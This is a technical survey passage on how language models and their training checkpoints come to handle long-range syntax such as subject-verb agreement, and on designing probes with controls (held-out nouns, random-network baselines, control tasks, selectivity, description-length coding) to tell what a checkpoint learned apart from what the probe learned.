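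Relative clauses raised the error rate. Among sentences with exactly one attractor, it was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% with one, and 25% when the clause had no introductory word like "that".

This LSTM was trained directly on agreement, with the right answers supplied, so its results show what such a network can learn under that kind of training. A language model's checkpoint has been trained only to predict the next word. Linzen and colleagues also tested language models, which did far worse. Their own model did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, and a Google model with about a billion parameters had a 28.5% error rate after a single attractor. They concluded that training a model to predict the next word was not enough for it to learn agreement.

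Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) soon overturned that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* by running a better-tuned LSTM on the same test. The LSTM was trained only to predict the next word, yet it came close to the accuracy of the network trained on agreement.

Gulordava and colleagues also wanted to prevent models from using meaning to choose the right verb form. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. They took real sentences with at least three words between the two words that had to agree, and replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical type. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model had to assign a higher probability to "finds" than to "find". The table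 gives percentage accuracy.

| | English, original | English, nonsense | Italian, original | Italian, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 65.9 | 42.5 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| 5-gram model | 63.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 | 52.8 |
| LSTM limited to five words | 70.2 | 58.2 | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| Full LSTM | 81.0 | 74.1 | 92.1 | 85.5 |
| People | – | – | 94.5 | 88.4 |

On nonsense sentences, the 5-gram model did no better than word frequency, while the full LSTM's accuracy fell only about seven points in either language. This is good evidence that the LSTM had learned something more abstract than which words go together. The English figures are shaky because they come from only 41 original sentences, some of them ambiguous. In "if you have any questions or need/needs", for example, "needs" could be a noun.

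According to a footnote, neither form of the verb was ever the model's most likely next word in the nonsense sentences. The most likely word was always a common one that fitted plausibly. This matters a lot for early checkpoints, because it shows that even a fully trained model can give the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one without either form being its most likely output.

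A drawback of nonsense sentences for early checkpoints is that their randomly chosen nouns are often rare. A checkpoint that hasn't yet learned that "shuttle" is singular will fail no matter what it has learned about structure. Common nouns are safer, and the experimenter can first check that the checkpoint picks the right verb form when the same nouns stand next to the verb.

Marvin and Linzen trained their LSTM on the same amount of Wikipedia text as Gulordava and colleagues, with much the same settings, but it scored only 50% to 57% on agreement after a phrase or relative clause. They suspect that their sentences were harder. A percentage for "long-range agreement" therefore means little unless the reader knows which sentences were tested.

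### How an LSTM carries number to the verb

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) took Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM, which has 1,300 units that each hold one number, set each unit to zero in turn, and repeated the agreement tests. Only two units, when zeroed, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the difficult sentences. Without the first, accuracy on plural subjects with a singular attractor ("The boys near the car greet…") fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Without the second, accuracy on singular subjects with a plural attractor fell from 87.2% to 54.2%.

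An LSTM unit updates its stored value C at each word according to

C_new = f × C_old + i × C_candidate

where f and i are gates between 0 and 1. To carry the subject's number past an attractor, a unit needs f close to 1, which keeps the old value, and i close to 0, which shuts the new noun out. Both units behaved roughly this way. A third unit was active from the subject to the verb and had unusually strong connections to their gates, in the directions that would hold the value in place. Since that unit's activity followed the structure of the sentence, Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the network was using some real syntax.

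The rest of the network also encoded the subject's grammatical number, but only over short distances. A classifier trained on the other units could recover the subject's number until the next noun appeared, and then gave that noun's number instead. The network therefore had both a shortcut that relied on the nearest noun and a mechanism that tracked the subject's number over long distances.

Lakretz and colleagues also noticed that the two long-distance units nearly always held the right grammatical number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suspected interference from the short-distance units. This is close to hidden competence, because the network contained the correct information but gave the wrong verb a higher score. However, they reported it as an informal observation about a fully trained model, and left the question of when these units appear in training to future work.

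With so few storage units, an LSTM may not be able to handle two long dependencies at once. In "The farmers that the parent near the cars loves swim", for example, "loves" has to agree with "parent" across "near the cars", and "swim" has to agree with "farmers" across the whole clause in between. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) describes earlier work in which LSTMs fell below chance on such sentences. People also made more errors on them, but stayed above chance.

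### What changed with Transformers

In transformers such as Pythia and OLMo, components called attention heads pull information into each position from selected earlier positions. A verb's position can therefore get information directly from the subject, however far back it is, so the model doesn't have to carry the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural) forward word by word.

*Language Models as Models of Language* reports that GPT-2-XL was nearly perfect on nested sentences when the inner dependency was short, far better than LSTMs. It had more difficulty when a three-word prepositional phrase was added inside the clause, and the researchers concluded that Transformers are fundamentally limited at long-range nesting. "Fundamentally" seems too strong for a result on models of that period.

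Attractors still affect recent models. People stumble less over the error in "The slogan on the posters were" than over the one in "The slogan on the poster were". *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) tested all eight combinations of singular and plural subject, attractor and verb, and found that Transformers reliably reproduce this effect after prepositional phrases. In correct sentences, the attractor had no clear effect. An early checkpoint that makes attractor errors may still have learned the agreement rule, because attractors also affect finished models and people.

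There is direct evidence that models learn to handle filler-gap sentences gradually. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) measures how strongly changes to models' internal states affect their handling of gaps as they train on up to 100 million tokens. The effect was about 0.8 on the paper's scale after 1 million tokens, about 3 after 10 million, and above 8 from around 50 million. By the end of training, it was 10.6 for sentences with "wh" words like "who". Effects within one construction were consistently larger than effects carried over from another, so the models had learned the dependency partly as a separate pattern for each construction.

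### Induction heads

Copying is the best-studied way a model uses distant context. If a text contains an unusual name like "Mr Dursley", an induction head helps the model predict "Dursley" when "Mr" appears again. The head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. The two occurrences can be far apart, as long as both fit in the model's input.

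*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) links the formation of induction heads to a sudden change in how well models predict text. The change didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it also appeared in small models trained on different data. Afterwards, models were worse at predicting tokens that broke an earlier pattern, as they would be if they had started copying.

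Singh, Moskovitz and Hill (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied this change in models trained on artificial data. By holding parts of the network's activity fixed throughout training, they identified three subcircuits that interact to produce an induction head. Some of these subcircuits might therefore exist before the model copies anything, though this is harder to establish in a real language model.

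*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that when induction heads form depends on the batch size (how many sequences each step covers), the context length, and how often word pairs repeat in the data. With larger batches or longer contexts, the heads formed after fewer steps but more tokens. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a minimal artificial task, the time the heads take to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the time. The task uses a modified Transformer, so this rule may not hold for a model like Pythia.

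An experimenter can test whether a checkpoint that writes gibberish can copy by giving it a string of random tokens, repeated once. If the model gives the tokens a much higher probability the second time, and the step-0 model doesn't, it is using information from many positions back. Word-pair statistics can't explain the result because the string is random. But success on this test doesn't show that the model can make verbs agree with their subjects, since in "The farmer near the parents smiles" there is no earlier "smiles" to copy.

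Later training seems to strengthen a model's ability to copy across long texts more than it creates that ability. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked retrieval heads, which fetch information from far back in the input, while a model received extra training on long texts. Of the top 30 heads, 24 stayed in the top 30 through the first 20 billion tokens of extra training, and after that the overlap stayed above 93%. The model had already finished its initial training, so the result doesn't show whether these heads were present at an early checkpoint.

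### The shape of the hidden states

A different approach is to measure how a model's hidden states are spread out. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) did this for checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2 in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They ran thousands of text passages through each checkpoint and took the last-layer hidden state of each passage's last token. They then found the directions along which these vectors vary most and calculated the share of the total variance, p_i, along each direction i.

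Their first measure, RankMe, is roughly the number of directions in use:

RankMe = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

If four directions share the variance equally, RankMe is 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2. The second measure, α-ReQ, is the exponent α in the approximation that the variance along direction i is proportional to i^(−α). When α is 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and when α is 2, it has a hundredth. A higher α therefore usually goes with a lower RankMe.

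Li and colleagues found the same three phases in both model families. In a short "warmup" phase, the hidden states collapse onto a few directions. At step 1,000, which they place in this phase, OLMo-2-7B was writing repetitive text. RankMe then rises two- to threefold in an "entropy-seeking" phase and falls in a "compression-seeking" phase. These phases are not visible in the training loss, which falls almost steadily.

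Li and colleagues link the compression-seeking phase to long-range use of context. They compared Pythia's probabilities with those of a predictor that finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training text and predicts what followed it there. On their questions, that run was at most five tokens long 89% of the time. Pythia's match with this predictor peaked late in the entropy-seeking phase and then leveled off. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose sharply at about the same point. From these two results, they infer that the models had moved on from short patterns to longer context.

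The order of events is interesting, but the inference is weak. A trivia question is short, and answering it mostly requires knowing the fact, so the jump could come from learning more facts. Li and colleagues didn't test agreement across attractors or any other dependency with a controlled distance. They report that accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, correlates with both measures across checkpoints, but any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. They call their findings "primarily correlational".

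Two of their results make it harder to infer long-range ability from the geometry. They reproduced all three phases in a simple linear model that only assigns inputs to classes, provided that some classes were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes. That model has no word sequences, so the phases can appear without any long-range dependencies to learn. And when they removed the ten directions with the most variance from Pythia-1B, its SciQ accuracy hardly changed (83.8% before, 84.9% after), while keeping only those ten cut it to 22.5%. Directions with little variance can therefore carry much of the useful information, and a collapsed early checkpoint could still separate singular from plural subjects along one of them.

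General scores are a poor substitute for directly testing long-range ability in much larger models too. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) compares models that had slightly different designs, were trained on the same data, and were then extended to handle long texts. Their loss at the end of initial training explained only 29% of the variation in their later scores on a long-context benchmark, and their scores on standard short tests were too similar to predict which models would do well.

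## Building a probe and separating its learning from the model's

A probe can search for a direction in a checkpoint's hidden states that separates singular from plural subjects, which the overall spread of those states doesn't reveal. But the probe learns too, so a high score may come from what the checkpoint has learned, what the probe has learned from its own training examples, or information that was already in the input.

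### A probe for subject number

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a 24-layer checkpoint keeps track of the subject's number across a phrase like "near the parent". The prompts stop just before the verb: "The farmer near the parent", "The farmers near the parent", "The farmer near the parents", and "The farmers near the parents". All four combinations appear equally often, and every noun appears as both the subject and the second noun, in both singular and plural, so neither the choice of noun nor the number of the second noun predicts the subject's number.

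The experimenter reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the verb from there. Reading it at "farmers" would only test whether the model encodes a plural noun while processing it.

The next step is to run the checkpoint on every prompt and save the hidden state at that position from each layer. If each hidden state is 1,024 numbers long, every prompt yields 24 lists of 1,024 numbers. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which turns one of these lists, h, into a probability:

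P(plural | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The probe has 1,024 weights, w, and one extra number, b. Training looks for the values that minimise

−Σ_i log P(correct label of prompt i | h_i) + λ‖w‖²

The sum is small when the probe assigns high probabilities to the correct labels. The λ term, called regularisation, penalises large weights, which limits how closely the probe can fit the quirks of individual examples.

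The experimenter trains a probe for every layer and for several values of λ, then picks the one that does best on a separate validation set. With 24 layers and five values of λ, there are 120 probes. If all 120 guessed at random on 200 independent prompts, the best would score about 59%, so the chosen probe's validation score means little. The result has to come from a third set of prompts that played no part in training or selection. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) follows this routine with probes that predict whether a model will succeed at a task. It trains one probe for every layer and position, selects one, and runs it once on the test data.

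### Why the test nouns must be new

Splitting the prompts at random, though simplest, is a mistake for this probe. The 60 nouns have two forms each, so there are only 120 word forms, and nearly all of them would appear in both the training and the test prompts. A probe with 1,024 weights can fit any labelling of 120 word vectors, as long as no vector is a linear combination of the others. It could therefore memorize that "farmers" is plural, "boys" is plural and so on, and score well on the test prompts even if the checkpoint had no general representation of number.

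The remedy is to split the nouns instead of the prompts, perhaps 36 for training, 12 for validation and 12 for testing, with both forms of a noun in the same set. To get "teachers" right, the probe then needs something that the hidden states for "teachers" share with those for "farmers" and "boys". *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) similarly keeps trials that share a passage together when it probes pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3.

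A tokenizer can still spoil the test by splitting a rarer plural into the noun and a separate "s", which lets a probe recognise unseen plurals by that one familiar token. Twelve test nouns can fill thousands of prompts, but those prompts are far from independent, so the margin of error depends mostly on the number of nouns.

### Why a random network can pass

At step 0, each token in the vocabulary has its own vector of random numbers. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so the current token's vector is still present after the last layer, and attention with random weights mixes in vectors from earlier positions. The hidden state at "parent" therefore mixes information about all the tokens so far, with some trace of their positions. A probe trained on enough examples can often recover this information.

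Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured how well a probe can do on a model that has learned nothing. They trained classifiers on the hidden states of several LSTMs, one of them untrained, to predict each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) and a much finer set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. When the classifiers were trained on all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM came within 3 points of the best language model on parts of speech and within 8 on the finer labels.

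When Zhang and Bowman cut the classifiers' training data to 1%, the untrained LSTM did worse than every trained one, and worse than a rule that gives each word its most common label regardless of context. They suspected that with plenty of data the classifiers had memorised particular combinations of words. To check, they trained classifiers to name a neighbouring word from a hidden state, and the untrained LSTM beat all the trained ones. Its hidden states preserved the words themselves better, and a classifier needs that information to memorise combinations of them.

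The problem goes beyond probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper applies the same idea to BERT, a Transformer that reads text in both directions, by giving it fully random weights. Using 300 film reviews, a simple probe still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. The paper notes that correcting for the number of comparisons removes this result. The problem is harder when a score is well above chance but a random network can match it.

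In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found many such cases in Pythia. They used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many features that are each rarely active. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature, and the feature was scored by how well the explanation picked out the tokens that activated it. Features from random networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector, so the network had no consistent information about which token it was reading.

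The features themselves differed, though, in a way the scores did not show. In the random networks, a typical feature responded to only one or a few tokens, at every layer. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens.

Some methods can tell trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ran its own search for features on random versions of three models. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for the random versions and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. In two of the random models, none of 175 candidate features reached the paper's threshold, and in the third 11 did. Whether a random network passes depends on the method, so an experimenter has to run the comparison to find out.

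### Which control catches which error

| Control | What the experimenter does | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | Trains the same probe on hidden states from step 0 | Crediting training with what random weights pass along |
| Random layers on trained word vectors | Keeps the checkpoint's input vectors and randomises the layers above | Crediting the layers with what single words already reveal |
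| Input tokens alone | Gives the probe the words and no hidden states | Treating clues in the wording as knowledge in the network |
| Random features | Replaces every hidden state with random numbers | Mistaking uneven labels or a lucky choice among many probes for a finding |
| Shuffled labels | Keeps the real hidden states and shuffles the labels | Underestimating how well a probe can do by chance on these hidden states |
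| Control task | Gives each word form a random label that never changes | Mistaking memorised words for a general property |

For the subject-number probe with new test nouns, the untrained baseline should score close to 50%, because the random vectors for "teachers" and "farmers" are unrelated. A higher score points to a design flaw, such as using plurals whose final "s" is a separate token. *The Dead Salmons* paper also suggests using partly trained checkpoints as baselines. For example, comparing a later checkpoint with Pythia at step 64 could show how much of the later score was already present when the model was still learning word frequencies and word pairs.

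A step-0 score of 50% isn't enough to show that a later checkpoint tracks subjects. Early training may give plural nouns similar input vectors because the same words tend to follow them, and even random layers would carry that similarity to the end of the prompt. The experimenter can check this by keeping the checkpoint's input vectors and randomising the layers above them. If the probe does as well as it did on the intact checkpoint, the trained layers have added nothing it can use.

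The wording alone can also get a probe surprisingly far. Imagine one that only counts the plural nouns in the prompt. It's right whenever both nouns have the same number, and it can't tell "The farmers near the parent" from "The farmer near the parents", since each contains one plural. On a balanced set its accuracy is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

A score of 75% from the hidden states would therefore not show that the checkpoint links the verb's position to the subject. As in the agreement tests, the prompts whose nouns differ in number need a separate score. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which probes models throughout pretraining, uses this kind of control in one of its tests. At each checkpoint, the probe has to score at least 10 percentage points higher than a classifier that is given only which words the text contains.

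Random features and shuffled labels both show what results the procedure gives when there is nothing to find, so the experimenter should repeat every step with them, including the choice of layer and λ. Shuffled labels are the more realistic control because they leave the real hidden states, which cluster by noun, unchanged. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used them to check a probe that predicts a model's final answer to multiple-choice questions. The probe scored 88.0% with the real labels and 28.2% with random ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

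Shuffling the labels prompt by prompt can't show whether a probe has memorised words, because "farmers" is then labelled singular in some prompts and plural in others, so the probe has no consistent label to memorise. Control tasks can detect this memorisation.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. In a part-of-speech control task, "dog" might always count as an adverb and "run" always as a preposition. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the only way to predict them is to recognise each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang then define

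selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 LSTM language model, using a linear probe and small neural networks with one or two hidden layers. The table gives percentages for part-of-speech tagging.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
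| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network can learn arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the arbitrary labels right, so using a simple probe does not rule out memorisation. Shrinking the network's hidden layer helped limit memorisation, but dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off units during training, barely did.

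On a harder task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on, the network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and its control 93.0%, for a selectivity of −0.7. On this task the network did beat the simpler probe, which scored 89.0%. Some of that advantage could come from real structure that only a more flexible probe can extract, but selectivity alone doesn't show how much.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). An untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's trained word vectors reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6. The second layer's accuracy is only 0.3 points above the untrained LSTM's, but its selectivity is the highest of the three, which suggests that probes on it rely less on recognising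 individual words.

A control task is redundant when the test nouns are new to the probe. The probe has never seen the random labels of those nouns, so it can only guess, and control accuracy is 50% by design. Selectivity is more useful when the experimenter can't hold words out. For example, English has too few words like "these" and "himself" to hold some out when testing a probe for singular versus plural.

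Arbitrary labels should be chosen to test for the shortcut the probe is suspected of using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut was position, since states from some positions in a chain of reasoning were more likely to have the probed property. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control. An experimenter who suspects that a number probe is reading the attractor could likewise shuffle the labels only among prompts that end in the same noun.

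Selectivity was misleading in at least one case. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, because information in the model's hidden states may also help predict them.

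### Counting the effort

Probes trained on two checkpoints can reach the same accuracy but need very different amounts of training to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured that difference in bits. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so the message is shorter when the probe is confident and correct.

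Bob doesn't have a trained probe to begin with. Under the online code, Alice sends the first block of labels at full price, which is one bit each when there are two possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and carry on until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, the total is

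L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their hidden states)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and most of the later ones roughly doubled the amount sent.

The following numbers are invented. Two checkpoints, A and B, each provide hidden states for 1,000 prompts. For simplicity, the probe assigns the same probability to every correct label in a block.

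| Labels sent | Probe trained on | A: probability of correct label | A: bits | B: probability of correct label | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.90 | 15 | 0.55 | 86 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.97 | 9 | 0.70 | 103 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 labels | 0.98 | 17 | 0.85 | 141 |
| Total | | | 141 | | 430 |

After training on all 1,000 labels, both probes might be 98% accurate on new prompts, so accuracy alone would not distinguish the checkpoints. The code for B is three times as long because its probe needed many more examples to learn the pattern. Sending the 1,000 labels without a probe would take 1,000 bits.

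Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison with this measure. On ELMo's input vectors, which don't yet include context, their probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). The online code was longer for the random labels (302,000 bits) than for the real ones (173,000 bits), which is the correct ranking. When they varied the size and depth of the probe, accuracy gave the wrong ranking in eight of ten settings, while code length gave the correct one in all ten.

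Another comparison tested ELMo against a version that kept the trained word vectors but had random layers. In part-of-speech tagging, the probe's accuracy was 97.8% on the first trained layer and 95.7% on the random one, a small gap. Encoding the tags took 192,000 bits with the trained layer and 294,000 with the random layer, about 53% more.

A careful data split is still necessary when measuring code length. If the same nouns recur in every block, the probe can shorten the code by memorising them quickly. For the subject-number probe, each block should include nouns that the earlier blocks didn't contain.

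### Is a better probe always a better measurement?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of holding a probe back. In their view, probing should estimate the mutual information between a label T and a hidden state R, which is the amount by which seeing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty in bits before seeing the hidden state, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss in bits, H_q(T | R), can't be lower than it, apart from sampling error. Therefore

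I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

When singular and plural are equally common, the entropy H(T) is 1 bit. If a weak probe has a loss of 0.6 bits, the hidden states contain at least 0.4 bits of information about number. If a stronger probe reduces the loss to 0.1 bits, they contain at least 0.9 bits, most of which the weak probe missed. On this view, a more accurate probe always gives a better estimate, and whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe learned the task is a false choice.

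Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity rewards probes that are bad at memorising. They point out that memorising is part of knowing a language, since nobody can work out the meaning of a new word from general rules.

The mathematics is right, but it makes mutual information useless for comparing checkpoints, as Pimentel and colleagues themselves explain. If no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, someone could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. This is true even of an untrained network. If a step-0 model gives every prompt a different hidden state, its hidden states contain the full bit about subject number, as the final model's do. A perfect probe would therefore get the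 same result at every checkpoint.

Training changes how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to want to measure "ease of extraction", and they recommend that future work define it properly. Their experiments comparing BERT's vectors with fastText's show why it matters. FastText gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, so in theory BERT's vectors can't contain less information. Yet on parts of speech, their estimate for BERT was higher in only five of 11 languages, because real probes trained on limited data couldn't extract everything. For labels that describe how words depend on each other, the estimate for BERT was higher in every language, by about 12% at most.

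When testing checkpoints, the experimenter should keep the probe simple and use the same type and amount of training data at every step, including step 0. Logistic regression is a natural choice because the model's readout is also linear. Code length is a good addition because it directly measures the effort needed to extract the information.

Pimentel and colleagues' argument is much stronger when a simple probe fails. In *Reasoning Theater*, a linear probe predicted the model's answer only 31.9% of the time, while a more flexible attention probe reached 88.0% on the same task. A low score from logistic regression may mean only that the information is present in a form a linear probe can't use.

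### Does a syntax probe rely on meaning?

Some probes try to recover a sentence's structure as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. These probes may rely partly on the words' meanings. In "The chef chopped the onions", anyone who knows that chefs chop and onions get chopped can guess most of the links without knowing any grammar.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested syntactic probes with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in ordinary sentences with invented words that kept the right endings, so the syntax trees stayed the same. They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using hidden states from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a BERT variant, and then tested them on both versions.

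All the probes did worse on the invented words. The first kind of probe got 15.4 percentage points fewer links right on average. The second kind predicts how many links separate each pair of words, and was compared with a baseline that always guesses the most common tree for a sentence of that length. Its lead over that baseline shrank by 53% for BERT and 77% for RoBERTa, and with GPT-2 it did worse than a baseline that just links neighbouring words. But the first kind still beat the strongest baseline by 20.4 points with BERT, so meaning can't account for all of its success.

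Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusions about how much syntax the models encode, because the drop may reflect the fact that the probes were trained only on real words rather than a weakness in the models. They would have preferred to train the probes on invented words as well but didn't have enough of them.

For early checkpoints, which have barely learned to handle real words, nonsense sentences made of common words are a better way to keep a probe from relying on meaning. This control matters less for the subject-number probe than for a tree probe, because "farmer" and "farmers" mean nearly the same thing and appear equally often as subjects.

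### Probing success across areas of grammar

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on what Transformer language models learn about syntax. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and the success rate hardly varied across areas of grammar. Accuracy based on the models' own sentence scores varied a great deal. On BLiMP, the median was above 85% for every type of agreement and below 75% for binding, quantifiers, island effects and several other areas.

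If probes measured how well a model handles a construction, they should fail more often where the model does. Graichen and colleagues take the mismatch as further evidence that a successful probe does not reliably show how good a representation is or whether the model uses it. They also note that researchers may be less likely to publish probes that fail, which would inflate the 85%.

The comparison is rough because the review uses actual accuracies for sentence scores but, for probes, counts only whether each study reported success. A probe that barely beats its baseline can therefore count the same as one that is almost perfect. Probe results can also differ between areas within a single study. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences scored between 0.76 and 0.99 on agreement but only 0.63 to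 0.84 on quantifiers. Results can differ widely between models as well. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained such probes on each of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the sets for the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B, which is about a thousand times larger.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) made a more direct comparison by training three tree probes on each of 32 models and checking whether the models with better probe scores also did better on BLiMP. It found no clear relationship, either overall or within individual areas of grammar. Tree probes are poorly suited to this comparison because their scores include every easy link in a sentence, while a BLiMP pair may depend on a single hard one. A fairer comparison would use a subject-number probe and a set of agreement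 pairs built from the same nouns.

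## When sentence structure becomes decodable during training

Since 2018, researchers have run the same probes on series of checkpoints to see when grammatical information appears. Nearly all studies of text models find some grammatical information early in training. But most of this early information concerns parts of speech, which reveal much less about sentence structure than the links between subjects and their verbs.

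Most of these studies use masked language models such as BERT, which learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. They don't write from left to right, so they have no gibberish stage to compare with the probe scores. The probe scores show when information appears inside a network, but not whether it appears before readable writing.

### The first studies, 2018 to 2022

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, trained a two-layer LSTM on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia and tested it after each of 50 passes through the text. The results of ordinary probes barely changed over training, even though the LSTM's predictions improved a lot. Saphra and Lopez concluded that probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns.

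The curves may be flat simply because the scores had finished rising before the first measurement. The LSTM had already trained on 227 million tokens by the first checkpoint, and later work on BERT found part-of-speech scores close to their final level after 133 million.

Saphra and Lopez turned instead to SVCCA, a method for comparing two networks. They trained separate LSTMs to predict a tag for the next word, such as its part of speech or the Wikipedia article it came from (its "topic"). They ran the language model and a tagger on the same text, kept the directions holding 99% of the variance in each, and looked for pairs of directions, one from each network, whose values rose and fell together. *SVCCA* (2017), which introduced the method, averages the correlations ρ_i over the pairs:

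similarity = (1 / min(m₁, m₂)) Σ_i ρ_i

where m₁ and m₂ are the sizes of the two layers. In practice the ceiling was about 0.64, the similarity between two copies of the language model that started from different random weights. Taggers trained on shuffled tags provided the floor.

The language model's upper layers were most similar to the part-of-speech tagger and least similar to the topic tagger, and their similarity to the topic tagger took the longest to stabilize. Saphra and Lopez infer that the model learned parts of speech before topic. Their inference about topic is shaky, because the upper layers stayed less similar to the real topic tagger than to the one trained on shuffled topics.

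In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) trained ALBERT, a Transformer and smaller relative of BERT, for 1 million steps. They used linear probes to test for parts of speech, phrase types, coreference (which words refer to the same thing) and semantic roles (who did what to whom). All four scores rose at about the same time. Parts of speech and phrase types improved quickly over the first 100,000 steps and then stopped improving, while semantic roles peaked at around 150,000 steps and then fell slightly. These results come from layer 8 alone, so the drop could mean that the information moved to another layer.

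Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, retrained RoBERTa for 1 million steps and tested about 62 checkpoints, with extra ones in the first 12,800 steps. Their linear probes covered parts of speech, phrases, names and the links between words. Across these tasks, 97% of the improvement came in the first 20% of training. Most scores on the BLiMP grammar tests rose at least as fast as the probe scores, so these results give no sign of a long period in which the probes succeeded while the model's own scores stayed low. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model took more than half the run to reach 97% of its best score, and on many reasoning tests it showed little or no learning.

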